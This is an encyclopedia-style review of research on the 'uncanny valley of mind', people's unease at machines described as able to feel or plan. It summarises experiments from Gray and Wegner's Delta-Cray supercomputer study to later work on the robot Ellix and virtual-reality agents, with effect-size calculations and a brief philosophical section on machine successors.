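# The uncanny valley of mind and aversion to machines with humanlike minds

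## Machines that look human and machines that seem to feel

The uncanny valley of mind is a proposed drop in people's acceptance of a machine when its mental abilities, rather than its looks, seem too human. The name adapts the uncanny valley, an older idea from robotics about machines that look almost human. Psychologists have studied the mental version since the early 2010s and still disagree about how general the aversion is and what causes it.

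A machine that seems to feel can make people uneasy even if it isn't a robot. In *Feeling robots and human zombies*, Gray and Wegner (2012) gave people in Cambridge, Massachusetts, a written description of an imaginary machine called "the Delta-Cray supercomputer". Some read that it was like a normal computer but much more powerful, while others read that it could feel some form of hunger, fear and other emotions. The machine had no face or humanlike body in either version, but the people who read about its feelings reported far more unease than those who read only about its power.

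### Mori's curve

Masahiro Mori, then a professor at the Tokyo Institute of Technology, published the original idea in 1970 in *Energy*, an obscure Japanese journal, and called it *bukimi no tani*. The English phrase "uncanny valley" first appeared in a 1978 book by Jasia Reichardt, according to *An Uncanny Mind*, an interview with Mori (Kageki, 2012).

*The Uncanny Valley* (Mori, 2012), the authorised English translation of Mori's essay, describes a graph with a thing's likeness to a human on the horizontal axis and an observer's affinity for it on the vertical axis. An industrial robot with an arm but no face sits near the origin. A toy robot with a head, a torso and limbs, which children grow attached to, is halfway up the first hill. Past the top of that hill, affinity falls sharply. Mori's example at the bottom is a prosthetic hand with veins, fingernails and fingerprints, which looks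 real at a glance. Affinity turns negative when someone shakes the hand and feels its limp, cold, boneless grip. The curve then climbs to a second, higher peak, where Mori places the healthy living person.

Mori thought that movement made the peaks higher and the valley deeper. He recalled a robot at the 1970 Osaka exposition with 29 pairs of artificial muscles in its face. When it smiled at half speed, it looked creepy instead of happy. He advised designers to aim for the first peak, not the second. He admitted that he had not thought deeply about why people have the feeling, but guessed that it is part of an instinct for self-preservation that protects people from nearby dangers, such as corpses.

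Mori had no data. Stein and MacDorman point out in *After confronting one uncanny valley, another awaits* that he meant the valley as a guideline for designers, never as a scientific theory. *No Place for Robots*, a critical rereading of Mori's Japanese essay, objects that the hypothesis has since gained an almost "natural-law"-like status.

### How well the evidence supports the valley of appearance

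Later researchers collected data, and most of it supports some effect of appearance. *A meta-analysis of the uncanny valley's independent and dependent variables* (Diel, Weigelt and MacDorman, 2022) pooled 247 effect sizes from 72 studies and found an average Hedges' *g* of 1.01, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.22. Hedges' *g* is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples, and by convention anything above 0.8 counts as large. The less precise studies reported bigger effects, which often happens when journals favour striking results. When Diel and colleagues dropped the 66 least precise effects, the estimate fell to 0.68, which is still substantial. The estimate was 1.34 for the climb from the valley up to the human, but only 0.64 for the fall into the valley from the first peak. This is awkward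 for Mori because the fall is the distinctive part of his proposal, whereas people could be expected to prefer a real human to a flawed copy even without his theory.

Mara, Appel and Gnambs (2022), in *Human-Like Robots and the Uncanny Valley*, found no fall in likeability when they looked only at actual robots. They gathered 49 studies, with 3,556 participants and 131 evaluations, in which people met a robot or saw it in a photograph or video, then rated its human likeness and likeability on the Godspeed scales, a standard questionnaire in robotics. They fitted a curve with linear, squared and cubic terms, which could rise, fall and rise again as Mori's does, but the fitted curve rose and then levelled off.

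But hardly any of the robots were humanlike enough to test the rest of the curve. The median of their average ratings for human likeness was 2.61 on a five-point scale, and almost none averaged above 3.5. A third of the evaluations were of one model, NAO, which is clearly a robot. Mara and colleagues concluded that they could neither confirm nor reject the drop.

The two results are compatible because Diel and colleagues included distorted faces, computer-made blends of two faces and animated characters, while Mara and colleagues left such images out. Almost-human pictures can certainly unsettle people, but it is less clear whether a physical robot would do so in the way Mori drew. Alipour, Hartmann and Alimardani (2025), in *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?*, still describe the evidence for the valley as mixed. *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (2025) cites findings that neuroticism and religious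 belief predicted who was susceptible to the effect, and that repeated exposure reduced the initial eeriness.

### What people take a mind to be

People react to how a thing looks, and they also attribute mental capacities to it, whether or not it has them. Psychologists call this second response mind perception. The field's vocabulary comes from *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007), an online survey of 2,040 people.

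The survey had 13 characters. Seven were living humans: a seven-week-old fetus, an infant, a five-year-old girl, an adult woman, an adult man, a man in a persistent vegetative state, and the respondent. The others were a frog, a family dog, a wild chimpanzee, a dead woman, God, and a robot named Kismet. Each respondent picked a question, such as which character is more capable of feeling pain, and answered it on a five-point scale for all 78 possible pairs. Eighteen questions were about mental capacities, and six were about personal judgements, such as which character the respondent would rather save from destruction.

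Gray and colleagues then looked at which capacities rose and fell together across the characters. They used factor analysis, which reduces many correlated ratings to a few underlying dimensions, and found two. The first, which they named experience, is the capacity to feel and sense. It accounted for 88% of the variance in the ratings and covered eleven capacities, including hunger, fear, pain, pleasure and rage. The second, agency, accounted for 8% and covered self-control, morality, memory, planning, thought, communication and the recognition of emotion in others.

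Adults scored highest on both dimensions. Harvard University's *What does it mean to have a mind?* (2007) reports that respondents credited the infant with much experience and little agency, and God with agency but hardly any experience. They saw the dead woman as having neither. They gave the fetus and the man in a vegetative state little agency and a middling level of experience. *Mind Perception Is the Essence of Morality* (Gray, Young and Waytz, 2012) summarizes animals as resembling children, with more feeling than self-control.

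Respondents read that one character, the robot Kismet, took in social signals and responded with its gaze, facial expression, posture and babbling. Despite this favorable description, people place robots below adult humans in agency, and Gray and Wegner call the difference in experience a "striking experience gap".

The evidence for two dimensions is open to dispute. The respondents were internet volunteers, 78% of them white and 70% Christian. The factor loadings, which measure how strongly each capacity is tied to each dimension, also don't always separate the two. In the supplement to the 2007 study, hunger loads 0.97 on experience and 0.15 on agency, and self-control shows nearly the reverse, but consciousness loads 0.71 on experience and 0.69 on agency. Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, called the two-part conclusion premature and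 argued for three components, which they labelled body, heart and mind. Experiments on machines have mostly avoided this problem by asking about capacities that clearly belong to one dimension. Gray and Wegner used pain and fear to measure experience, and planning and self-control to measure agency.

The 2007 survey also linked the two dimensions to moral judgement. Across the 13 characters, agency correlated with how much people thought a character would deserve punishment for causing a death (0.82, against 0.22 for experience), while experience correlated with how much it would pain them to harm the character (0.85, against 0.26 for agency). By this pattern, people who think a machine has feelings would also think it can be wronged.

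### The uncanny valley of mind

Stein and MacDorman define the uncanny valley of mind as people's aversion to machines that "behave, think, or even feel too humanlike". Its horizontal axis is how humanlike a machine's mental life seems to an observer, whereas Mori's was how humanlike a machine looks and moves. A machine can provoke this aversion by seeming to have feelings, even if it has none. Designers can try to avoid Mori's valley by giving a robot a cartoon face, but that option wasn't available for the Delta-Cray computer, which had no face.

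Gray and Wegner proposed that the two effects are partly the same. A humanlike face may unsettle people because it leads them to see feelings behind it, in which case the android and the supercomputer are unsettling for the same reason. They did not claim that this explains every case, and they acknowledged a problem for it: monkeys also seem to show the effect of appearance, probably without wondering what a face can feel. Psychologists' main explanations for the aversion to machine minds are that such machines threaten human distinctiveness, mix categories people keep apart, and conflict with what people expect of a machine.

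"Valley" is a loose word for this second effect, because comparing a computer with feelings to one without them can show a fall in acceptance but not a later recovery. Alipour and colleagues set a strict standard for claiming a valley: at least five levels of human likeness, independent ratings of that likeness, a direct measure of eeriness, and a dip that departs clearly from a straight line. They list Gray and Wegner's work among the studies that fall short. The supercomputer finding is still evidence of a drop in acceptance, but it does not establish a valley.

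People also often prefer to rely on a human rather than software for a given task, for reasons that have little to do with whether the software seems to feel. *Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025) treats this "AI aversion" separately from both valleys. For example, someone who wants a human doctor to read a scan may have no view on whether the software could be afraid.

### Eeriness, disgust, fear and dislike

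Researchers have measured the negative response to machines with different questions, and the answers do not all mean the same thing. Diel and colleagues counted 39 measures of feeling in the 72 studies they reviewed. The meaning of the vertical axis on Mori's graph is also uncertain. Reichardt translated Mori's label for it, the coined word *shinwakan*, as "familiarity", but the bottom of the valley lies below zero, and nothing can be less familiar than something wholly new. The translation "affinity" has since replaced "familiarity".

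| Measure | Items |
|---|---|
| Unease, in Gray and Wegner | "uneasy", "unnerved", "creeped out", each from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely) |
| Eeriness index | opposed pairs, among them plain–weird, predictable–eerie, bland–uncanny, ordinary–supernatural, predictable–thrilling |
| Threat index | threatening, eerie, uncanny, dominant, harmless |
| Likeability index | pleasant, likable, attractive, familiar, natural, intelligent |

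Eeriness is the specific sense that something is creepy or uncanny. Gray and Wegner avoided the word "uncanny" because the words they used instead are more common and less ambiguous. Disgust is revulsion, and researchers who ask about it usually think of it as an evolved defence against disease. Fear is a response to danger. Dislike is the least specific of the four, because a low score for pleasantness may reflect a robot's colour, its manners or the story around it. Diel and colleagues point out that a viewer may have warm feelings for the conductor in the animated film *The Polar Express* while finding the animation uncanny.

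These responses overlap. In one study that Diel and colleagues cite, fear and disgust predicted ratings of "eerie" and "creepy" better than anxiety did. In another study they cite, "uncanny" and "eerie" grouped with words about threat, while "strange" and "unfamiliar" grouped with words about anxiety. Some of the indices also mix the responses. The threat index includes "eerie", and a person who found a machine merely thrilling would raise its score on the eeriness index.

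The choice of measure limits what a result can support. Mara and colleagues measured likeability, so their levelling curve doesn't show whether some of those robots were both likable and eerie. The choice matters more when someone wants to draw a moral from the response. If people fear a machine, one can ask whether it is dangerous. If it disgusts them, one can ask whether they could catch something from it, which they couldn't from a supercomputer. It is much harder to name a fact that would make eeriness an apt response.

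### The question about machine successors

The people who read about the Delta-Cray judged a single imaginary computer, whereas a machine successor would be an artificial being or population that replaces humanity as the main bearer of civilisation. If such a population had feelings and most people recoiled from the idea, would their reaction be a reason to think the succession unacceptable?

It would be a reason only if the aversion varied with the thing in question. Write *A* for the fact that people feel the aversion and *U* for the claim that the succession would be unacceptable. Then *A* is evidence for *U* only if

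$$P(A \mid U) > P(A \mid \text{not } U),$$

that is, only if people are more likely to recoil from an unacceptable successor than from an acceptable one. If they would feel the same unease either way, the unease leaves the question where it was. Mori's corpse shows what success would look like. Corpses can carry disease, so a feeling that keeps people away from them responds, roughly, to a real hazard, even in someone who knows nothing about infection.

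The corresponding hazard is hard to identify for a machine that feels, and the 2007 survey makes the aversion more puzzling. People attend to the capacity for experience when they consider whom it would be painful to harm, yet the same capacity unsettles them in a computer. A successor civilisation without any experience would contain nobody who could enjoy or suffer anything, which on most views of what matters is a worse prospect than one full of feeling beings. The aversion is therefore a reaction either to something else about feeling machines that does count against them, such as a danger to the remaining humans, or to something with no bearing on whether they would be acceptable successors. Gray and Wegner ended their paper with a related open question, whether moral intuitions have any connection with the uncanny valley.

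## Experiments that describe a machine as able to feel

Most of the evidence for an uncanny valley of mind comes from experiments in which people read about a machine without interacting with it. Researchers randomly assign people to read one of several versions of a description, one of which gives the machine feelings, and compare how uneasy the readers are. Gray and Wegner used this design in 2012 with a supercomputer called Delta-Cray, and other researchers have since repeated it with robots and smart speakers. People who read about a machine with feelings keep reporting more unease, but the difference is much smaller in large recent samples than it was in 2012.

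### A face, a computer and a man who cannot feel

The first of Gray and Wegner's three experiments tested the effect of a robot's appearance. They recruited 120 people at subway stations and campus dining halls and showed each of them a 12-second video of Kaspar, a lifelike robot from the University of Hertfordshire. Some saw Kaspar's face, while others saw it from behind, with only its wiring and electrical parts visible. On a scale from 1 to 5, average unease was 1.77 for the face and 1.32 for the wiring. People who saw the face also rated Kaspar as more capable of feeling pain and fear (1.71 against 1.30), but no more capable of planning and self-control (1.87 against 2.00).

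Gray and Wegner then tested whether the face unsettled people partly because it led them to see feelings in the robot. They used a Sobel test, which combines two estimates. One, *a*, is how much seeing the face raised perceived experience. The other, *b*, is how strongly perceived experience went with unease among people who saw the same video. The test divides the product of the two by its standard error:

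$$z = \frac{ab}{\sqrt{b^2 s_a^2 + a^2 s_b^2}}$$

Here $s_a$ and $s_b$ are the standard errors of *a* and *b*. The result was 2.28. Researchers usually treat values above 1.96 as statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce them.

This is weak evidence about causes, as Gray and Wegner acknowledged. They controlled who saw the face but not who saw feelings in it, so *b* is only a correlation. People who already found the face creepy may have been more willing to believe that the robot had feelings. The experimenters also knew which video each person was watching. A score of 1.71 is close to "not at all", so the average viewer thought Kaspar could feel very little.

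The supercomputer experiment dealt with the problem of correlation, because Gray and Wegner decided which readers learned that the computer had feelings. Forty-five people with an average age of 19 each read about a computer that was merely powerful, one that could feel hunger and fear, or one that could "independently execute actions", control itself and plan ahead. This time the experimenters did not know which version each person had. Average unease was 3.27 for the feeling computer, 1.36 for the planning computer and 1.22 for the merely powerful one. The last two did not differ significantly. Gray and Wegner concluded that "we are happy to have robots that do things, but not feel things".

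However, the description of feelings was stronger than the description of planning. It raised the computer's rating for experience from 1.03 to 4.53, while the description of planning raised its rating for agency from 1.83 to 3.97. People may therefore have felt some of the extra unease because the computer with feelings seemed less like an ordinary one. Gray and Wegner also thought the planning computer was less unsettling partly because people are already used to machines that act on their own.

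In the last experiment, forty-four people saw a picture of a man and read that he was "quite normal", that he could not plan or make goals, or that he could not feel pain, pleasure or fear. The man who could not feel made people more uneasy (2.88) than the man who could not plan (1.98) or the normal man (1.88). Gray and Wegner connected this to the philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that behaves like an ordinary person but has no conscious experience.

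The result rules out the simplest explanation of why the supercomputer unsettled people, which is that they find the capacity for experience creepy in itself, because here the lack of experience unsettled them. Gray and Wegner propose that people expect humans to feel and machines not to, and become uneasy when something breaks either expectation. But a man who can't feel fear might also seem ill or dangerous, and Gray and Wegner gave psychopaths as an example of people who are unnerving because they seem unable to feel. The data were also noisy. The normal man scored only 3.68 out of 5 for the capacity to feel, with a standard deviation of 1.73, so some people must have rated a man they knew to be normal as hardly able to feel anything.

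### Whether feeling is what sets humans apart

Gray and Wegner added a small side study to the supercomputer experiment. They asked 28 people online how well words for experience, such as "hunger", and words for agency, such as "self-control", characterised typical humans and typical computers. On an 11-point scale, the words averaged 7.20 for humans and 1.26 for computers. The gap was about the same for both kinds of word, so the study gave no evidence that experience sets humans apart from computers more than agency does.

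Gray and Wegner used the side study to answer the objection that experience words might simply sound more human than agency words, in which case the experiment would have shown only that people dislike computers described as humanlike. The side study did not support that objection. But it raised a puzzle, because if planning separates humans from computers as much as feeling does, a planning computer should be about as strange as a feeling one. The result also fits poorly with the "striking experience gap" they had drawn from the 2007 survey.

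They answered that people's stated opinions differ from their gut expectations. They cited a follow-up in which people openly rated agency as more characteristic of the human mind than experience. Another follow-up used an implicit association test, which compares how quickly people sort words when two categories share a response key, and found that people linked "human mind" more strongly with experience words. The test result comes from unpublished data, and 28 raters are too few to settle what people think separates humans from machines. The claim that people are uneasy about computers that feel is therefore better supported than the claim that they are uneasy because feeling is the essence of being human.

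### The same conversation with different speakers

People who read about a machine have to picture it, and they may picture something different once they learn that it has feelings. Stein and Ohler (2017) avoided this problem by showing everyone the same scene. Their paper, *Venturing into the uncanny valley of mind*, gave the effect its name. Ninety-two people entered a virtual-reality chat program and watched two characters have an emotional, empathetic conversation. The news site ZME Science described the characters as a man and a woman in a virtual plaza.

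Stein and Ohler showed all participants the same recording of a conversation between characters but described it to them differently. Some participants were told that humans controlled the characters, and others that a computer did. Within each group, some were told that the characters were following a script and others that they were acting for themselves. Participants found the conversation eeriest when they thought the speakers were autonomous artificial intelligences.

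The characters' faces, voices and words were identical across the groups, so they can't explain the difference in eeriness. Dislike of computers can't explain all of it either, since computer characters following a script seemed less eerie. Ratings of the characters' human likeness and attractiveness did not differ significantly between the groups, which suggests that the story about the speakers did not change how people saw the characters. But with 92 people split into four groups of about 23, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

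It is harder to tell which mental ability caused the unease. Stein and Ohler attributed it to the emotions and social understanding that people saw in the characters. An autonomous program that comforts someone seems to have feelings, but it also seems to choose its own words and recognise another person's emotions. The 2007 survey placed emotion recognition under agency. The experiment is therefore evidence of an aversion to machines with humanlike minds in general, but it doesn't show that experience matters more than agency.

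### Tools, agents and experiencers

*The Uncanny of Mind in a Machine* (Appel, Izydorczyk and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments in which people read short descriptions of "a new generation of robots". Participants found a robot that could feel the eeriest, one that could plan ahead and control itself less eerie, and one that was only a tool the least eerie.

The middle result differs from that of Gray and Wegner, who found no significant difference between the planning computer and the ordinary one. Average unease in their 2012 experiment was slightly higher for the planning computer, by 0.14 points, or about 0.4 standard deviations. With 15 people in each group, an experiment would detect a true difference of that size only about one time in five. Agency may well have unsettled some of their readers a little, but the experiment had too few people to detect it reliably.

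Appel and colleagues also found that the differences in eeriness shrank when they introduced the robot as working in nursing. Presenting the robot as male or female did not change the pattern. There was some evidence that the effect varied nonlinearly with the reader's age.

The nursing result suggests that people's reactions to a machine's feelings depend on the setting. Grundke, who wrote a 2023 doctoral dissertation on the uncanny valley of mind, suggests that a concrete setting may help because people can see why a designer would give the machine a mind. People are familiar with the idea of a nurse who feels something for patients, but see no obvious reason for a supercomputer to feel hunger. This matters for judgements about machine successors, because machines that lived for their own sake would have no such job to make their feelings seem reasonable.

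Gray and Wegner had not tested a machine that could both feel and plan. Taylor and colleagues did in 2020, in an experiment that Grundke cites as extending the effect beyond robots. They asked 115 adults to rate a hypothetical future smart speaker with experience, agency, both or neither. Participants found the speaker with experience alone significantly more uncanny than the speaker with agency alone and the speaker with neither. They also found the speaker with both more uncanny than the speaker with neither, but the difference between the speaker with both and the speaker with agency alone only approached significance. With about 29 people in each group, this last comparison is too imprecise to show whether agency makes feelings easier to accept.

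### Larger samples in Germany and the United States

Grundke, Appel and Stein (2024) reported the most careful version of the experiment in *Aversion against machines with complex mental abilities*. They registered their hypotheses and exclusion rules before collecting data, which makes it harder to choose a favorable analysis afterwards. They recruited 391 German speakers, with an average age of 30, through chat groups and social media for the first sample. The second sample was 617 Americans, with an average age of 47, recruited through the survey platform Prolific and chosen to match the census on age, sex and ethnicity.

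All participants read about a robot named Ellix with arms, hands and more than 100 sensors. In one version, Ellix was a tool that followed instructions, avoided bumping into people and could not learn. In the other, it had a personality, self-control, morality and memory, and it planned ahead and acted independently. Its developers were using algorithms that made hunger, fear, pain and pleasure "truly sentient to it". Participants did not learn whether Ellix was real. They then rated their unease on Gray and Wegner's three items, but on a scale from 1 to 7.

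In Germany, the average was 3.38 for Ellix with a mind and 1.91 for Ellix as a tool. In the United States, the averages were 3.78 and 2.40. Both differences were far too large to be due to chance. The second sample was older, more varied and from another country, so the effect clearly isn't limited to students in one American city.

The experiment can't show which part of the description unsettled people. The Ellix with a mind was described as having both experience and agency, so the experiment does not test Gray and Wegner's claim that feeling is the main problem. This Ellix also made its own decisions, while Ellix the tool did what people told it. A reader might have worried about losing control of the machine without caring whether it could feel pain. That worry would be a response to a realistic threat (a perceived danger to safety or control) and would have little to do with the machine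 seeming too human.

Grundke and colleagues also excluded people who could not say afterwards which version of Ellix they had read about, 33 in Germany and 50 in the United States. They had planned this in advance, and it is reasonable to drop inattentive readers. But the results describe only people who took in the description, and the average effect among everyone who started the survey would probably be somewhat smaller.

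### How large the difference is

Comparing these experiments takes a common unit, because the scales differ. The usual one is Cohen's *d*, which is Hedges' *g* without the correction for small samples. For the feeling and planning computers of 2012, Gray and Wegner's averages and standard deviations give

$$d = \frac{3.27 - 1.36}{\sqrt{(0.61^2 + 0.39^2)/2}} = \frac{1.91}{0.51} \approx 3.7.$$

Grundke and colleagues reported a *d* of 0.98 in Germany and 0.74 in the United States. They also calculated a *d* of 1.08 from Appel and colleagues' data, comparing a robot described as able to feel with one described as a tool, with no setting specified.

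These numbers are easier to grasp as probabilities. Pick one reader at random from each group. If ratings in both groups follow a normal distribution with the same spread, the difference between the two readers' ratings has a standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$ times as large as the spread within a group. The chance that the reader of the unsettling description gives the higher rating is then

$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

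where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A *d* of zero gives 50%, the same as a coin toss. For the American sample, 0.74 divided by 1.41 is 0.52, and $\Phi(0.52)$ is about 0.70. A random American who read about Ellix with a mind would therefore be the more uneasy of the pair about 70% of the time, and the reader of the tool version would be more uneasy in most of the remaining cases.

| Comparison | Average unease | Scale | *d* | Chance of the higher rating |
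|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray and Wegner: Kaspar's face and its wiring | 1.77 and 1.32 | 1–5 | 0.65 | 68% |
| Gray and Wegner: feeling and planning computers | 3.27 and 1.36 | 1–5 | 3.7 | over 99% |
| Gray and Wegner: man without feelings and normal man | 2.88 and 1.88 | 1–5 | 1.1 | 79% |
| Grundke and colleagues, Germany: Ellix with a mind and as a tool | 3.38 and 1.91 | 1–7 | 0.98 | 76% |
| Grundke and colleagues, United States: Ellix with a mind and as a tool | 3.78 and 2.40 | 1–7 | 0.74 | 70% |

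Many people chose the bottom of the scale, so the ratings do not follow a normal curve and the percentages are approximate. Even so, the supercomputer's *d* of 3.7 would mean that almost nobody who read about the planning computer was as uneasy as a typical person who read about the one that could feel. Effects that large are very rare in studies of people's attitudes.

The small sample only partly explains the larger result in 2012. With 15 people in each group, the margin of error is wide, from roughly 2.5 to 4.9, but even the bottom of that range is well above the later results. In 2012 the averages for the two computers were 1.91 points apart on a scale that spans four points, or 48% of its length. The averages for Ellix differed by 25% of the scale's length in the German sample and 23% in the American one. The raw difference was therefore about twice as large in 2012, rather than four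 or five times. The rest of the gap comes from closer agreement among Gray and Wegner's readers, whose ratings had a standard deviation of about 13% of the scale, compared with 24% in the German sample and 31% in the American one.

People of a similar age from one city might well give more uniform answers than a cross-section of the United States. The supercomputer may also have seemed stranger in 2012 than Ellix did after ChatGPT arrived, which Grundke and colleagues say revived public debate about machines with humanlike abilities. We can't tell from the averages and deviations alone how much each of these mattered. The later figures are a better guide to how most people would respond to a description of a feeling machine, because those samples are far larger and more varied.

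The later averages, 3.38 and 3.78, are also modest, as both are below the midpoint of 4 on a scale from 1 to 7. The typical reader's response was closer to mild or moderate unease than to revulsion. However, the American ratings had a standard deviation of 1.94, so the average covers many people who were barely bothered and a good number who were strongly unsettled.

### Who is most unsettled

Grundke and colleagues wanted to know what separates these people. Before anyone read about Ellix, they measured four traits: belief in a monotheistic religion, the tendency to see human qualities in objects and animals, negative attitudes towards robots, and affinity for technology, meaning how much people enjoy dealing with technical systems. They then fitted a model of this form for each trait:

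$$E = b_0 + b_1 M + b_2 z + b_3 M z$$

*E* is a person's unease, *M* is 1 for readers of the version with a mind and 0 for readers of the tool version, and *z* is the person's trait score in standard deviations above the average. The coefficient $b_2$ shows whether people with more of the trait feel more or less unease about Ellix as a tool. The mind adds $b_1 + b_3 z$ to a person's unease, so $b_3$ shows whether this extra unease is larger or smaller in people with more of the trait.

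The table gives the extra unease for people one standard deviation below and above the average on each trait. The figures for religiosity and for seeing human qualities in things are calculated from the coefficients that Grundke and colleagues published.

| Trait | Germany: low, high | United States: low, high | Significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative attitudes towards robots | 1.07, 1.96 | 1.10, 1.63 | yes, in both |
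| Affinity for technology | 2.00, 0.97 | 1.67, 1.00 | yes, in both |
| Seeing human qualities in things | 1.73, 1.21 | 1.65, 1.09 | no (*p* = 0.080 and 0.056) |
| Monotheistic religiosity | 1.44, 1.56 | 1.46, 1.28 | no |

People who already disliked robots reacted more strongly to the mind, and people who enjoyed technology reacted less strongly. Neither trait eliminated the effect. Americans well above average in affinity for technology still rated Ellix with a mind a point higher than Ellix as a tool.

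People's prior attitudes to robots predicted how uneasy they felt overall, but did little to change how much the robot's mind affected their unease. In the American sample, the version a person read accounted for 12% of the variation in unease and their prior attitude for another 28%, so attitude was a better guide than whether the robot could think and feel. Letting the effect of the mind vary with attitude added only 0.4%. The corresponding figures in Germany were 20%, 20% and 2%. The link between attitude and unease is partly circular, because the attitude questionnaire partly covers robots' social influence and emotional displays, and people who object to those are unlikely to welcome Ellix.

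Grundke and colleagues expected people who readily see human qualities in things to be less disturbed by either robot, but found no such general difference. They also expected these people to react less to a robot's mind. That prediction just missed significance in both samples. The American coefficient for this trait was −0.28, slightly larger in size than the 0.26 for negative attitudes, which was significant because it was estimated more precisely. The German coefficient was similar, at −0.26. Combining the two *p*-values by a standard method gives about 0.01, so the effect is probably real. Grundke and colleagues suggest that people who already talk to their cars are less surprised by a machine that feels.

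More religious participants felt slightly more unease about both robots in Germany, but not in the United States, and religiosity did not change the extra unease about the mind in either country. Grundke and colleagues had expected believers who see humanity as the high point of creation to feel most threatened by a machine with humanlike abilities, so the result counts against at least that version of the identity-threat explanation. But few participants were very religious. The average score was 2.03 out of 7 in Germany and 2.87 in the United States, so the samples are a poor test of what devout people think.

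### What a written description can test

Researchers use written descriptions partly because no laboratory can show participants a robot that everyone agrees can suffer. A description also lets researchers change one thing and hold the rest constant, if they write the versions carefully. Grundke defends the method on these grounds but points out that such artificial scenarios are very different from real situations, so the results may not carry over.

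People who encounter a real machine judge from its behaviour whether it feels anything, whereas people who read about Ellix are told. Most accept this. The German readers gave Ellix with a mind an average of 5.36 out of 7 for mental abilities, and the Americans gave it 4.77. This is partly an advantage for the question about machine successors, because someone asked whether a civilisation of feeling machines could acceptably replace humanity also has to take the feelings as given. But someone who accepts for the length of a survey that a robot feels pain may not believe it in the way they believe that a dog feels pain, and their unease may be more about the idea of a feeling machine than about any being they think exists.

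A description also leaves the machine's looks to the imagination. Readers may picture an android from a film when told that Ellix has fears and a personality, but something more like a warehouse machine when told that it follows instructions. Some of the unease would then come from the imagined body, so appearance would affect the results even though the researchers were trying to exclude it. Stein and Ohler's fixed scene guards against this, but most of the other experiments do not. Grundke and colleagues cite several later studies, one of them by MacDorman, which suggest that a machine's looks may predict aversion better than the mind people see in it. Ratajczyk has since tested appearance and type of mind together.

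## What happens when people see, hear or meet the machine

Most experiments on machines that can feel change only a written description of the machine. Karl MacDorman objected in 2024 that such experiments can't explain how people respond to a figure in front of them. Someone who recoils from an android is reacting to its face, perhaps without wondering what it feels, whereas readers who were uneasy about the Delta-Cray supercomputer were reacting to an idea. Gray and Wegner had treated these two reactions as partly the same, so MacDorman's objection challenges their account of lifelike robots even if their findings about the supercomputer are right.

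MacDorman pooled ten experiments in a meta-regression, which checks whether some feature of the experiments predicts how large an effect each one found. In its simplest form, the model is

$$d_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1 S_i + e_i.$$

Here $d_i$ is how much a description of feelings increased eeriness in experiment *i*, $S_i$ is 1 if participants also saw or met the machine and 0 if they only read about it, and $e_i$ is the residual. The description's effect is $\beta_0$ when participants only read about the machine and $\beta_0 + \beta_1$ when they also saw or met it.

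According to *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* (Jang, Lee and Song, 2026), descriptions of a machine's feelings had a negligible effect when a physical stimulus came with them, and appearance often affected eeriness more than the ascribed feelings did. In the equation, $\beta_1$ would be negative and would almost cancel $\beta_0$.

Ten experiments are few for this kind of comparison, and those that showed a machine may have differed from the rest in other ways. Stein and Ohler's experiment also doesn't fit the pattern, because its participants saw the characters and still responded to the story about who controlled them.

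A negligible effect could also have more than one explanation. People who see the machine may doubt the description, since a stiff plastic face doesn't look as if it could feel pain. If so, a machine that convincingly seemed to feel might still unsettle them. Alternatively, people may believe the description but react so strongly to the machine's looks that its feelings add little. According to Jang and colleagues' summary, MacDorman still considered mind important for AI without a body and expected its influence to grow as AI advances.

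### A guessing game in a virtual café

An experiment can test these possibilities more directly by varying both a machine's looks and its supposed mind. *Perceiving Artificial Agents* (Ratajczyk, 2025) reports one that Ratajczyk ran with three colleagues in Poznań. Participants wore a virtual-reality headset and played twenty questions with a character across the table in a virtual café. For some, the character was a realistic human. For others, it was a robot with a humanoid body but hardly any facial features.

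The experimenters told some participants that an AI controlled the character and others that another participant in a different room did. In fact, a hidden experimenter chose the character's lines from 46 recordings by an actor, who spoke flatly enough to pass for either a human or an AI. To make the AI seem capable of feeling, the experimenters had participants in the AI groups read a mock newspaper article about empathetic virtual characters, and told them that AI systems could recognise emotions in speech and react as humans do. In every group, the character made small remarks about its feelings during the game, for example that it was glad to have managed.

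Afterwards, 116 people rated how frightening, repulsive, strange and disturbing the character was, each on a scale from 1 to 4. They also rated how likable it was and how much it resembled a human. Sensors on their fingers recorded heart rate and skin conductance, which rises with slight sweating and is a common measure of arousal.

| Outcome | Appearance | Supposed mind | Combination of the two |
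|---|---|---|---|
| Eeriness | robot eerier (*p* = 0.049) | no clear effect (*p* = 0.337) | no clear effect (*p* = 0.304) |
| Likability | no clear effect (*p* = 0.373) | no clear effect (*p* = 0.264) | matching pairs more likable (*p* = 0.015) |
| Resemblance to a human | human character higher (*p* < 0.001) | no clear effect (*p* = 0.180) | no clear effect (*p* = 0.087) |
| Heart rate | no clear effect (*p* = 0.377) | faster with a supposed person (*p* = 0.009) | no clear effect (*p* = 0.893) |

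Ratajczyk and his colleagues titled their paper "Matter Over Mind", but the eeriness ratings are too imprecise to support such a firm conclusion. With two groups of about equal size, one can convert the test statistic *F* into an approximate Cohen's *d*:

$$d \approx 2\sqrt{\frac{F}{df}}$$

The *df* is 112, the number of participants minus the number of groups. The *F* of 3.95 for appearance gives a *d* of about 0.38, and the *F* of 0.93 for the supposed mind gives about 0.18. Each estimate has a margin of error of roughly 0.36, so the effect of the supposed mind could be as large as 0.55. That would be a moderate effect, though smaller than those Grundke and colleagues found for the robot Ellix. The two estimates are also too close together to show that appearance matters more.

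### Why the supposed mind made a difference in one experiment only

Stein and Ohler found a clear effect in virtual reality, perhaps partly because they compared autonomous programs with scripted ones. Ratajczyk instead compared an AI that could supposedly feel with a person, who can feel too. Without a machine that felt nothing, he couldn't test whether feelings make a machine eerier.

His human condition was also strange. These participants believed they were playing against a person whose voice sounded flat because it had passed through software, and half of them saw that person as a robot. If they found this eerie too, it would have reduced the difference between the supposed person and the supposed AI.

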